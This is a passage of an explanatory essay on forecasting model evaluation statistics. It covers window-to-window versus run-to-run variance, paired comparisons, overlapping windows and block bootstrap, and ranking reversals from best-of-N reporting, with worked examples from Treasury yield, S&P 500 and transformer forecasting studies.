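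These three rows are too unreliable to use for ranking models. The count of 11 out of 16 is a little uncertain because one of the five exceptions depends on the Informer row, and a corrected value could also change which configuration of PatchTST or TFT is best. DHR-ARIMA, a statistical model, has a similar duplication. Its sliding and expanding versions have the same means at four maturities but different standard deviations. None of the RNN and PatchTST figures in the table above come from duplicated rows.

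### Why these are window-to-window figures

Singh and colleagues describe the appendix figures only as standard deviations of the RMSE and MAPE. Their procedure strongly suggests that these figures measure the spread over test windows. The published means are averages over windows, and the team doesn't mention retraining any configuration with a different seed, so the window scores are the only repeated scores in the procedure.

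The naive forecast provides a more direct check because its score doesn't change between runs. Its standard deviation over runs would therefore be zero. On the one-year yield, its mean RMSE is 0.136 with a standard deviation of 0.177, so that variation must come from differences between test windows.

The software the team used for the RNN gives weaker support. Nixtla's documentation page *RNN* lists a default random seed of 1. If the team kept the default, every training run of the RNN used the same seed. But they may have changed it, or the version they used may have had a different default.

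A standard deviation larger than the mean makes sense across windows, though it would be strange across repeated runs of a well-behaved model. An RMSE can't be negative, so a mean of 0.136 with a standard deviation of 0.177 implies many windows with small errors and some with very large ones. Interest rates fell over the decades the study covers. According to Singh and colleagues, this made the RMSE fall over time and the MAPE rise, because the same error is a larger percentage of a lower yield. In the last block, the naive forecast has an RMSE of 0.125, lower than its overall average, but a MAPE of 8.1%, compared with 5.1% overall. So part of the window-to-window standard deviation of MAPE reflects the level of interest rates.

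Readers can also calculate two other standard deviations from the published means. The RNN's four configurations have RMSEs of 0.146, 0.154, 0.174 and 0.196 on the one-year yield, with a standard deviation of 0.022. For the configuration with the lowest of these RMSEs, which uses a sliding window and differenced input, the standard deviation is 0.013 across the six maturities and 0.194 across test windows on the one-year yield. A table could label any of these three "standard deviation of RMSE", although the largest is 15 times the smallest. The run-to-run standard deviation is unknown.

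The RNN with the expanding window therefore had a slightly more even percentage error across four decades. That could matter to someone who wants to avoid very bad periods, but it isn't evidence that the expanding window makes training more repeatable.

Training luck adds to the window spread of the neural networks, because the team trained a new network for each window. It adds nothing to the naive forecast's spread of 0.177. The RNN's spread is only a little higher, at 0.194, which suggests that most of it also comes from the periods themselves. But a small amount of luck could still matter for close rankings. If the RMSE of each of the 2,236 windows varied independently between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the overall mean would have a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.05 / √2,236, or about 0.001. The standard deviation of the difference between two such means would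 be about 0.0015, nearly the whole gap between the two PatchTST configurations. Neighbouring windows have almost the same training data, so their luck may be similar, and less of it would then average out.

### Comparing two models window by window

It may still be possible to tell the models in the Treasury study apart despite their large standard deviations. Suppose model A has RMSEs of 4, 4, 4 and 12 in four windows, and model B has 5, 5, 5 and 13. Each has a standard deviation of 4, which is four times the gap between their means. But B is worse by 1 in every window, so the differences have a standard deviation of zero. The fourth window is harder for both models by the same amount, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty.

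With $d$ for the difference between the two scores in a window, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ for the models' standard deviations over windows, and $\rho$ for the correlation between their scores, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(d)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) uses this formula to compare models that answer the same requests about time series, and explains that variation shared by both models partly cancels. If the correlation is zero, the variances add. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which is about tests of language models, notes that the variance of the difference can fall to zero if the scores are perfectly correlated, as they are in the example of A and B.

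The standard deviations of the two PatchTST configurations are 0.2067 and 0.2060. Singh and colleagues don't publish the correlation between the window scores, so take 0.99 as a hypothetical value. The variance of the difference is then

$$0.04272+0.04244-2\times 0.99\times 0.2067\times 0.2060\approx 0.00085$$

The standard deviation of the difference is then about 0.029. With no correlation, it would be about 0.292, ten times as large. A reader therefore can't tell from the published standard deviations alone whether the gap of 0.0016 between the means is clear or negligible. That depends on the correlation, which a researcher can calculate only from the scores in each window.

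Correlations in other fields are often much lower than 0.99. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared scores on original and altered versions of the same images. Depending on the set of images, pairing reduced the variance of the difference to between about a third and 0.87 of its unpaired value. When both scores have the same variance, this ratio equals $1-\rho$, so the correlations would be between roughly 0.13 and 0.67. However, whether a model gets a single image right is a much noisier score than an average error over 15 days. Two versions of PatchTST also probably make very similar errors, because most sensible forecasts of Treasury yields stay close to the last observed value. A correlation of 0.99 is plausible here, but so are 0.95 and 0.999, which would give quite different answers.

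*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for language-model tests, calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance because it needs no extra data. The researcher only has to keep the score from each window. A reader who has only the two means and standard deviations has to assume a correlation or ignore the pairing.

Pairing removes shared difficulty but doesn't measure training luck. If model A had a lucky run and model B an unlucky one, A may beat B in most windows, and the differences will look consistent. Retraining both models could remove A's advantage, but adding windows can't reveal that possibility when the same trained networks forecast every window.

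### Why overlapping windows are not independent

The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of independent windows. The Treasury study has about 2,236 windows, but they aren't independent, because each covers 15 business days and starts five days after the previous one. Neighbouring windows therefore share 10 days, windows two steps apart share five, and most test days appear in three windows.

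For a long sequence of $N$ windows with variance $V$, the variance of the average is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\bar{d})\approx\frac{V}{N}\Big(1+2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_k\Big)$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between windows $k$ steps apart. If the shared days were the only link between windows, the correlations would be roughly 2/3 for one step, 1/3 for two steps and zero beyond that. The bracket would then equal 3, and the 2,236 windows would carry about as much information as 745 independent ones. This is also about the number of windows that would fit into the test period without overlapping.

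Here is the gap of 0.0016 between the two PatchTST configurations, divided by its standard error, for several hypothetical correlations between their scores:

| Correlation between the two configurations | SD of the difference | Gap in standard errors, 2,236 windows | Gap in standard errors, 745 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.292 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.092 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.029 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
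| 0.999 | 0.009 | 8.0 | 4.6 |

Researchers commonly consider a difference clear if it is at least about two standard errors. With a correlation of 0.99, the gap reaches that threshold if we count every window as independent, but not if we allow for the overlap between windows.

The overlap can be much larger. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) moves a 400-day window forward one day at a time, so neighbouring windows share 399 days. The paper reports the percentage of windows with a positive result only to describe how persistent the result was, and doesn't treat the windows as independent repetitions.

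Even windows that don't overlap can be related, because calm and turbulent periods may last for months. Zhang and colleagues' results on synthetic electricity data show how much this can matter. Each forecast covered 24 hours and the next began 24 hours later, so the 365 test windows had no hours in common. HopFormer's average MASE was 0.204 lower than that of TimeMixer, another network, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.156 to 0.253. The two models' standard deviations over windows were 0.070 and 0.234, so the standard deviation of the difference can't exceed their sum, 0.304, whatever the correlation between the models. If the 365 windows were independent, the interval would extend at most 0.031 to either side of the average difference. The actual interval extends about 0.049, at least 1.5 times as far.

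*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) reports a similar effect for forecasts of US economic growth, inflation and interest rates. Allowing for dependence over time roughly doubled the width of the intervals around one model's improvement over another.

Both studies used a block bootstrap, which draws stretches of consecutive windows and joins them until the sample is as long as the original. This preserves the dependence between neighbouring windows within each stretch, which an ordinary bootstrap loses by drawing windows one at a time. The method calculates the average difference in each of thousands of such samples and uses the spread of those averages as the uncertainty.

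The blocks have to be long enough to contain the dependence between errors. *Expert System for Bitcoin Forecasting* (2025) forecasts 70 steps ahead and uses blocks of 70, because errors up to 69 steps apart are expected to be correlated. Zhang and colleagues require blocks of at least the horizon divided by the spacing between origins. For the Treasury study, this minimum would be 15 / 5 = 3 windows, although slow changes in interest rates would be a reason to use longer ones.

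Longer blocks leave fewer separate pieces of data to draw from. Zhang and colleagues required at least 48 test windows for a block length of 12. They had only 46 for the Rossmann store sales, so they left that result blank.

When a study covers several series, researchers also have to decide whether to treat test periods or series as the independent observations. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) has nine series with four overlapping test periods each. Resampling the 36 periods as if they were independent gives intervals that the paper describes as too narrow. The paper also resamples whole series first and then periods within each series, which accounts for the dependence but relies on only nine series. Its main test takes the average difference for each series and compares the observed result with all 512 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the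 nine differences. Even if one method wins on all nine series, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/512, or about 0.004.

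## How run-to-run spread reverses a ranking

A ranking reversal occurs when repeating the runs of two models, or summarising them differently, changes which model appears better. Whether retraining would reverse a ranking depends on the gap between the models' average scores and on how much each model's score varies from run to run. Readers can estimate the probability of a reversal from the means and standard deviations that many papers already report.

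### The chance that one run picks the better model

Let model A have a long-run mean error of $\mu_A$ and a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma_A$, and model B have $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$. Suppose that A is better, so $\mu_A<\mu_B$. A researcher trains each model once and gets the right order if B's error minus A's error is positive. If the runs are independent, this difference has a mean of $\mu_B-\mu_A$ and a variance of $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2$. If the scores also roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), so does the difference, and

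$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_B-\mu_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed variable falls below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. It is 0.5 for $z=0$, 0.84 for $z=1$ and 0.98 for $z=2$. The probability of getting the wrong order is $1-P$.

When both models have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2$. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this equal-variance formula for tools that help researchers interpret language models. If the means differ by one standard deviation, comparing one run of each model gives the right order 76% of the time. If they differ by two, it does so 92% of the time. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend judging models by the probability that one run of A beats one run of B, because a difference between averages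 ignores the variance.

Averaging $n$ runs of each model divides both variances by $n$, so the probability becomes

$$P_n=\Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\,\frac{\mu_B-\mu_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Four times as many runs therefore have the same effect as doubling the gap.

### Thirty runs each of 24 networks

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, trained every network configuration 30 times, so their study suits this calculation well. They forecast the closing level of the Standard and Poor's 500, an index of large US companies' share prices, one trading day ahead. Their data run from January 2006 to July 2025, and the last 966 trading days, starting in September 2021, form the test period. The networks received five days of nine series: the closing level, five economic and market indicators such as the unemployment rate,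 and three indicators that traders calculate from past prices.

They tested LSTMs and plain RNNs in 12 sizes each. For each size, they chose the learning rate and other training settings once, using validation data from the end of the training period. They then trained each network 30 times with those settings, for 720 runs in all. The data and test period were the same every time, so the standard deviations below measure variation between runs. RMSE is in index points, and "50, 20" means a layer of 50 units followed by one of 20.

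| Units | LSTM RMSE | LSTM MAPE (%) | RNN RMSE | RNN MAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.48 ± 0.51 | 0.850 ± 0.011 | 56.78 ± 0.70 | 0.891 ± 0.013 |
| 30 | 54.06 ± 0.56 | 0.843 ± 0.010 | 56.69 ± 0.93 | 0.890 ± 0.016 |
| 50 | 55.75 ± 0.78 | 0.868 ± 0.015 | 56.27 ± 0.83 | 0.881 ± 0.014 |
| 100 | 55.63 ± 0.82 | 0.863 ± 0.015 | 57.18 ± 1.66 | 0.897 ± 0.024 |
| 150 | 55.37 ± 0.91 | 0.857 ± 0.014 | 58.79 ± 7.06 | 0.922 ± 0.100 |
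| 200 | 56.81 ± 1.40 | 0.881 ± 0.022 | 56.16 ± 2.73 | 0.888 ± 0.045 |
| 10, 5 | 55.44 ± 0.77 | 0.865 ± 0.015 | 56.12 ± 0.61 | 0.880 ± 0.011 |
| 20, 10 | 55.42 ± 0.75 | 0.871 ± 0.017 | 55.61 ± 0.66 | 0.868 ± 0.011 |
| 50, 20 | 55.21 ± 0.79 | 0.862 ± 0.015 | 55.27 ± 0.83 | 0.864 ± 0.015 |
| 100, 50 | 57.41 ± 1.14 | 0.904 ± 0.021 | 54.71 ± 0.61 | 0.849 ± 0.009 |
| 150, 100 | 54.41 ± 0.50 | 0.847 ± 0.009 | 55.04 ± 0.69 | 0.861 ± 0.014 |
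| 100, 50, 20 | 56.09 ± 0.97 | 0.884 ± 0.021 | 53.97 ± 0.31 | 0.837 ± 0.004 |

Among the single-layer RNNs, the one with 200 units has the lowest mean RMSE, 0.11 points below the one with 50 units. The standard deviation of the difference between one run of each is $\sqrt{2.73^2+0.83^2}$, or about 2.85. The gap in means is 0.039 times that standard deviation, so if each network were run once, the 200-unit network would have the lower RMSE about 51.5% of the time. The 50-unit network has the lower mean MAPE, and it would have the lower MAPE in about 56% of single-run comparisons.

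The LSTMs with 30 and 10 units are easier to separate. Their means differ by 0.42 and the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 0.76, so the 30-unit network wins about 71% of single-run comparisons. If two teams each trained both networks once, they would disagree about the winner 41% of the time (2 × 0.71 × 0.29).

Here are the same calculations for more runs, with two further pairs:

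| Lower mean RMSE vs higher | Gap | 1 run each | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN 200 vs RNN 50 | 0.11 | 51.5% | 53% | 55% | 58% |
| RNN 100, 50, 20 vs LSTM 30 | 0.09 | 56% | 62% | 67% | 78% |
| LSTM 30 vs LSTM 10 | 0.42 | 71% | 89% | 96% | 99.9% |
| RNN 100, 50, 20 vs LSTM 100, 50, 20 | 2.12 | 98% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

One run of each network is nearly enough to reach 95% for the last pair, but the first pair would need about 1,800 runs of each. The second pair are the two best networks in the study, and even 30 runs don't firmly establish their order.

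These percentages treat the published means and standard deviations as exact, but both are estimates from 30 runs. The gap of 0.11 between the two RNNs has a standard error of 0.52, so the 50-unit network could easily be the better one. If the gap is allowed to vary by two standard errors either way, the 200-unit network's chance of winning a single comparison is between 37% and 65%. The same calculation for the two LSTMs gives 58% to 82%. All 30 runs of a configuration also share one choice of training settings, so another search for settings could shift a whole row of the table.

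Sitaula and Opitz give the RMSE of their best network, the three-layer RNN, as 53.97 ± 0.31 in the results table but 54.62 ± 0.64 in the text below it. If the second figure is right, the 30-unit LSTM is the best network and would beat the RNN in 74% of single-run comparisons. Sitaula and Opitz later report ten RNN runs for an ensemble, with a mean of 53.97 and a standard deviation of 0.37, which supports the table's figure. But the mean of the ten LSTM runs also matches that network's earlier mean, 54.06, to the second decimal. The mean of ten fresh runs would match this closely only about 3% of the time for the RNN and 2% for the LSTM, so the ensemble figures may not be an independent check.

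Evidence from other fields supports both parts of the calculation. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared random forests with logistic regression on 2,047 classification datasets. Random forests combine many randomised decision trees, while logistic regression gives the same result every time. Changing the seed changed which method appeared better 10.4% of the time. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared ways of shrinking language models in eight settings, using five seeds. In five settings, the winner depended on the seed. The ranking by five-seed average was much steadier. In six of the eight settings, it changed in fewer than 5% of resamples of the seeds and test questions, though that 5% is approximate because there were only five seeds to resample.

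### Comparing the networks with the naive forecast

The naive forecast has an RMSE of 53.16 and a MAPE of 0.817%. Every network in the table has a higher mean on both scores. The five linear regression models that Sitaula and Opitz tested also have higher means on both, with RMSEs from 54.63 to 55.19.

The naive forecast has no run-to-run variance, so only the network's standard deviation remains in the formula. A single run of the three-layer RNN has about a 0.4% chance of beating the naive forecast, compared with about 5% for the 30-unit LSTM. The LSTM's chance is higher, despite its higher mean error, because its error varies more between runs.

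Ensembles of ten networks came slightly closer to the naive forecast, with an RMSE of 53.90 for the LSTM and 53.71 for the RNN, which are 0.16 and 0.26 below the average of their individual members. Sitaula and Opitz compared each ensemble with the naive forecast using the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference in squared error over the test days could be due to chance. The p-values were 0.18 and 0.25, so neither difference was statistically significant. For the RNN ensemble, a rough 95% interval calculated from the published test statistics runs from 0.4 points better than the naive forecast to 1.5 points worse.

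Yet the average over 30 runs of the three-layer RNN is 0.81 points worse than the naive forecast, with a standard error of only 0.06. The two results are compatible because the standard error measures variation from retraining on the same 966 days, while the test measures uncertainty from the choice of days. Another 30 runs would almost certainly average worse than the naive forecast on this test period, but the order could change in a different four years.

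Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, combine the two kinds of uncertainty. They work on medical images and want the probability that the true order of two models is the opposite of the published one. With $SE_{\text{test}}$ for the uncertainty due to a limited test set, the standard error of the difference between two single runs becomes

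$$SE=\sqrt{SE_{\text{test}}^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

Like the formula for $P$, this assumes independent runs and roughly normal scores. A larger test set shrinks the first term and leaves the other two unchanged. If both models have a run-to-run standard deviation of one percentage point and the published gap is also one point, the probability of the wrong order is about 24% even with unlimited test data. In simulations by Sanchez and colleagues, gaps of about one point were also unreliable whatever the size of the test set.

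### Best-of-N reporting

Best-of-N reporting means publishing only the lowest error among $N$ runs. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one run scores below $x$, all $N$ runs score above $x$ with probability $(1-F(x))^N$. This falls as $N$ grows, so the lowest score tends to be lower the more often someone tries. For normal scores, its expected value is

$$E[\min]=\mu-c_N\,\sigma$$

The constant $c_N$ depends only on the number of runs. It is 1.163 for 5 runs, 1.539 for 10, 1.867 for 20 and 2.043 for 30, according to a table from the University of Washington. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) derives the same formula for accuracy, but with a plus sign because the highest score is best.

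Here are the expected lowest RMSEs for the two best networks in the stock-index study:

| Runs | LSTM 30 | RNN 100, 50, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.06 | 53.97 |
| 5 | 53.41 | 53.61 |
| 10 | 53.20 | 53.49 |
| 20 | 53.01 | 53.39 |
| 30 | 52.92 | 53.34 |

The RNN has the lower mean, but the LSTM has the lower expected minimum because its scores are more spread out. The ranking reverses when $c_N$ exceeds the gap between the means divided by the gap between the standard deviations. That ratio is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, and $c_2$ is 0.564, so two runs of each network are enough. With 20 runs, the LSTM's expected minimum also drops below the naive forecast's 53.16. The chance that at least one of 30 runs beats the naive forecast is about 81% for the LSTM and 13% for the RNN.

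The normal formula seems reasonable for networks this stable. For ten runs of the three-layer RNN with a mean of 53.97 and a standard deviation of 0.37, it predicts a minimum of 53.40, and the lowest of the ten ensemble members scored 53.24.

Best-of-N reporting also favors teams that do more runs. If one team publishes the best of 30 runs of the 30-unit LSTM and another publishes the best of five runs of the same network, their RMSEs will differ by about 0.49 on average, which is more than the difference between the means of the 30-unit and 10-unit LSTMs. Readers can correct for this only if they know $N$. Bajgar and colleagues looked at more than ten papers that tested models on one reading-comprehension dataset and found that most reported only the best model's score, without the number of runs. A best-of-N result is also hard to refute, because worse scores in later runs don't contradict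 the claim that one run did well.

Roth measured how the bias grows with the number of seeds on 1,965 of the classification datasets, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Reporting the best of five seeds raised the average AUC of random forests by 0.012, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing, because its runs are identical. The forests' gain from 100 seeds was about 2.2 times their gain from five, as the normal formula predicts. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives an approximation of $c_{100}\approx 2.50$, about 2.2 times $c_5$. The bias was much smaller on large datasets, where scores vary less. In a separate experiment, the gain from the best of ten seeds was 0.137 with 50 rows of data and 0.005 with 10,000.

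Choosing the run with the best validation score and reporting its test score is more defensible than reporting the best test score. Bajgar and colleagues show that it shrinks the expected gain from $c_N\sigma$ to $\rho\,c_N\sigma$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between validation and test scores across runs. They trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension network 370 times with fixed settings, and found correlations of only 0.10 and 0.18, respectively. If $\rho$ were 0.1 for the 30-unit LSTM, the run with the best validation score out of 30 would have an expected test RMSE of 53.95, compared with 52.92 for the run with the best test score.

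The correlation rose to 0.83 when Bajgar and colleagues also varied the reading network's settings at random. Picking the best of five networks then raised expected test accuracy from 61.3% to 63.3%. This gain matters to someone who plans to train several networks and use the best one. For that purpose, the researchers propose estimating the expected best of a fixed number of runs, such as five, from a larger number of runs, so that teams that did different numbers of runs can compare their results.

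### Choosing among many models

The same bias appears when researchers try many models and pick one by its score. According to *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the best validation error becomes more misleading with more candidates and a wider spread of scores, and candidates with more variable scores are chosen more often than they should be.

*4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes a forecasting program, uses simulations to estimate how often a model beats the naive forecast by luck. The program trained ten models on each of 200 simulated random walks, on which no model can truly beat the naive forecast, and tested them on 60 months. The model with the best test score beat the naive forecast in 32% of cases. When the program chose the model using only training data, the chosen model still did so in 21% to 25% of cases, depending on the type of simulation.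 Most of these false successes therefore came from luck with a short test period, and choosing on the test set added about 10 percentage points. Also requiring a significant Diebold–Mariano test cut false successes to 1% or less, but the program then missed most of the real improvements in other simulations.

Sitaula and Opitz estimate that best-of-N reporting lowers the published RMSE by one to three points in studies like theirs. This fits the formula, which gives reductions of 0.8 to 3.1 points for 10 to 30 runs and standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.5. They list two other common practices that make stock forecasts look better than they are: leaving out the naive forecast and smoothing the test data before measuring the error. Smoothing, they say, can lower RMSE by another 10 to 20 points. They argue that the three practices together can turn a properly measured RMSE of about 55 into a published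 34. Their results tables cover only unsmoothed data, so the 34 has less support than their other figures. If they are right, smoothing accounts for most of the difference, but best-of-N reporting alone can still move a network's RMSE from just above that of the naive forecast to just below it.

### What the best of 180 runs suggests

This happened among the single-layer RNNs. The lowest RMSE in their 180 runs was 52.99, which beats the naive forecast by 0.17, although even the best configuration's mean was 3 points worse than the naive forecast. The normal formula predicts these minima for 30 runs of each size:

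| Units | Mean RMSE ± SD | Expected lowest of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.78 ± 0.70 | 55.35 |
| 30 | 56.69 ± 0.93 | 54.79 |
| 50 | 56.27 ± 0.83 | 54.57 |
| 100 | 57.18 ± 1.66 | 53.79 |
| 150 | 58.79 ± 7.06 | 44.37 |
| 200 | 56.16 ± 2.73 | 50.58 |

By this calculation, best-of-N reporting would rank the 150-unit network first, even though it has the worst mean. The record of 52.99 probably came from one of the three networks with the largest spreads, because even 180 runs of the 50-unit network would have an expected minimum of about 54.0.

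But the predictions for the two least stable networks are far too low. No run scored below 52.99, so the best 150-unit run was at least 8.6 points worse than predicted and the best 200-unit run at least 2.4 points worse. If the scores were normal with these means and standard deviations, the chance of all 30 runs scoring above 52.99 would be about 0.1% for the 150-unit network and 2% for the 200-unit one.

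A large standard deviation without any very low scores suggests a few very high ones. For example, 29 runs with an RMSE of 57.5 and one with 96.2 would have a mean of 58.79 and a standard deviation of about 7.06, as published for the 150-unit network. The real scores were surely more varied, but one or two failed runs could produce most of that spread. Sitaula and Opitz attribute the spread to unstable training at a learning rate of 0.1 and expect a finer search over lower rates to help. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) describe a milder version of this pattern in image generators, where changing only the order of the training data gave mostly similar scores and an occasional bad run.

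The 51.5% calculated for the 200-unit and 50-unit networks may also be wrong if some runs failed. Suppose that 29 of the 200-unit runs averaged 55.68 with a standard deviation of 0.83, and one failed with an RMSE of about 70. The mean and standard deviation would still be 56.16 and 2.73, but a 200-unit run would now beat a 50-unit run about 67% of the time. The same published figures could therefore describe either a near tie or a network that usually wins but occasionally fails badly. Readers need the 30 individual scores to tell which is the case. A paper that published only the best run would hide the failures.

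## Choosing between a lower mean and a lower spread

The network with the lowest average error may vary a lot from run to run, while another is slightly worse on average but more consistent. The better choice depends on how someone will use the trained networks and on whether the spread comes from moderate variation in all runs or from a few failed runs.

### Four forecasting models, 100 runs at a time

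Coakley and Gundersen did 186 experiments, 28 on image classification and 158 on forecasting, with 100 runs each. They used deterministic operations, so only the seed differed between runs. The forecasting models were NLinear (a single linear layer), TSMixer (small multilayer perceptrons), and two transformers, iTransformer and Autoformer. For the shortest forecasts, the models ranged from about 10,000 parameters in NLinear to 10–15 million in Autoformer.

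The team used six datasets: four of electricity transformer temperatures (ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2), one of road traffic and one of weather. Each model received 96 past time steps and forecast the next 96, 192, 336 or 720. iTransformer ran out of GPU memory on two of these tasks, leaving 94 combinations of model, dataset and horizon. The score was the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the forecast error.

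A statistical test rejected a normal distribution for 59 of the 94 sets of scores (63%), and 37 of those were far from normal. For images, it rejected a normal distribution for 12 of 28 sets. In *Generalization performance distributions along learning curves*, Turan, Loog and Tax (2026) repeated each experiment 1,000 times with classical classifiers and found that about 94% of the distributions weren't normal. Their scores varied because they drew different training data each time, so the 63% and 94% aren't directly comparable, but neither study supports assuming a normal distribution by default.

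Coakley and Gundersen also counted unusually bad runs. With $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ for the scores that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the runs, a run is unusually bad if its error is above

$$Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

Normally distributed scores would exceed this limit in about 0.35 runs out of 100. The forecasting models exceeded it in 2.83 runs out of 100 on average, compared with 1.0 for image classifiers trained from scratch. Unusually good runs, defined in the same way at the other end, averaged 0.36 out of 100 for the forecasting models, almost exactly the normal rate. The forecasting scores therefore depart from a normal distribution mostly because too many runs have unusually high errors.

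NLinear alone produced 135 of the 266 unusually bad forecasting runs, or 5.6 per 100 of its runs. Autoformer averaged 3.0, TSMixer 1.4 and iTransformer 1.1, so the last two were close to the image classifiers. The researchers conclude that forecasting models are less robust than image classifiers, but four models are too few to say much about forecasting in general.

### Does a low mean go with a low spread?

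Across the 94 forecasting results, models with lower mean errors tended to have narrower ranges (the highest score minus the lowest). The correlation was 0.42, which Coakley and Gundersen call moderate and statistically significant. Squaring it shows that the mean accounts for about 17% of the variance in the range. Mean performance is therefore a weak predictor of robustness, although Coakley and Gundersen write that it does not predict robustness.

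The correlation also mixes datasets of different difficulty. Suppose that two models have these invented scores:

| | Mean error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy dataset, model A** | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| **Easy dataset, model B** | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| **Hard dataset, model A** | 0.40 | 0.030 |
| **Hard dataset, model B** | 0.42 | 0.020 |

On each dataset, the model with the lower mean has the wider range. Across all four rows, the correlation between mean and range is 0.87 because the hard dataset raises both, so the pooled correlation would mislead someone choosing a model for one dataset.

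The published results show something similar. Autoformer had the highest mean error in all 24 combinations of dataset and horizon, and the widest range in 23 of them. Without it, the pooled correlation falls to 0.28. In pairwise comparisons of the other three models on the same dataset and horizon, the model with the lower mean had the narrower range in only 26 of 67 cases, excluding one tie. In 17 of the 24 combinations, the model with the lowest mean did not have the narrowest range.

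Among reasonably good models for one task, a low mean does not indicate a low spread, although that claim is too strong for the pooled data. Model size is not a reliable guide either. The smaller model had the narrower range in 111 of 138 comparisons, but comparisons between the two middle-sized models, iTransformer and TSMixer, were split almost evenly.

Mean and spread are more closely linked when a single model is trained for different lengths of time. Coakley and Gundersen trained each model on ETTh1 for different numbers of epochs with early stopping turned off. Across training lengths, the correlation between mean error and range was between 0.62 and 0.99. Autoformer was best after one epoch, with a mean of 0.4593 and a range of 0.0876. After ten epochs, the mean had risen to 0.5109 and the range to 0.2688. Stopping Autoformer early improves both, so there is no trade-off between them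 for this model.

### A close case on ETTh1

In the same experiment, there was a trade-off between mean and spread for forecasts 96 steps ahead. TSMixer trained for 40 epochs had a mean MAE of 0.3919 and a range of 0.0041, while NLinear trained for 10 epochs had a mean of 0.3922 and a range of 0.0008. TSMixer's mean was less than 0.1% lower, but its range was about five times as wide.

Coakley and Gundersen don't give standard deviations for these rows, but the range of 100 normal scores averages about five standard deviations. That suggests roughly 0.0008 for TSMixer and 0.00016 for NLinear. With those values and the assumption of normal scores, several reasonable criteria give these results:

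| Criterion | TSMixer | NLinear |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | **0.3919** | 0.3922 |
| 95th percentile | 0.3932 | **0.3925** |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | 0.3936 | **0.3925** |
| Expected best of 10 runs | **0.3907** | 0.3920 |

The 95th percentile is the error that 95% of runs stay below. For normal scores, any such percentile equals $\mu+z\sigma$, where $z$ is 0 for the median, 1 for the 84th percentile and 1.645 for the 95th. If model A has the lower mean and the larger standard deviation, the order changes at

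$$z^*=\frac{\mu_B-\mu_A}{\sigma_A-\sigma_B}$$

Here $z^*$ is 0.0003 / 0.00064, or about 0.47, which corresponds to the 68th percentile. TSMixer is better at every percentile below that and NLinear at every percentile above it. All of these differences are small, though, at only about 0.2% even at the 95th percentile.

The trade-off also depends on how training ends. In the main experiments, which used early stopping, TSMixer had both the lower mean (0.3921 versus 0.3952 for NLinear) and the smaller range (0.0033 versus 0.0269) on the same task. NLinear's range had been 0.0349 after two epochs and shrank steadily from there, so its range in the main experiments was probably wide because early stopping ended some runs too soon.

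Coakley and Gundersen suggest that the epoch with the best mean approximates the result of early stopping, although they note that different seeds may stop at different epochs. The approximation works well for TSMixer and iTransformer but badly for NLinear, whose range was 0.0010 after nine epochs and 27 times as wide with early stopping. The low spread at nine epochs came from training every run for long enough and is not a property of NLinear itself.

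### Why measures of spread disagree

Different measures of spread can rank the same models differently. These are the results for ETTm1 at 720 steps:

| Model | Mean MAE | Standard deviation | Range | Unusually bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMixer | **0.4412** | 0.0012 | 0.0072 | **1** |
| NLinear | 0.4510 | **0.0003** | **0.0023** | 14 |
| iTransformer | 0.4582 | 0.0015 | 0.0068 | 2 |
| Autoformer | 0.5028 | 0.0123 | 0.0586 | **1** |

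NLinear is the most consistent model by standard deviation or range, and Autoformer is by far the least. But NLinear has the most unusually bad runs, and Autoformer ties for the fewest. This is because the limit for an unusually bad run depends on the width of the middle half of a model's own scores. NLinear's middle half is so narrow that a run only slightly worse than the rest falls outside the limit, while Autoformer's is so wide that a much worse run can still count as ordinary.

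NLinear's 14 outliers are harmless here, since its worst run is only 0.0023 worse than its best. Coakley and Gundersen chose outlier counts to compare forecasting with image classification, which uses a different score. When choosing between models on one dataset, the size of the bad errors matters more than their number.

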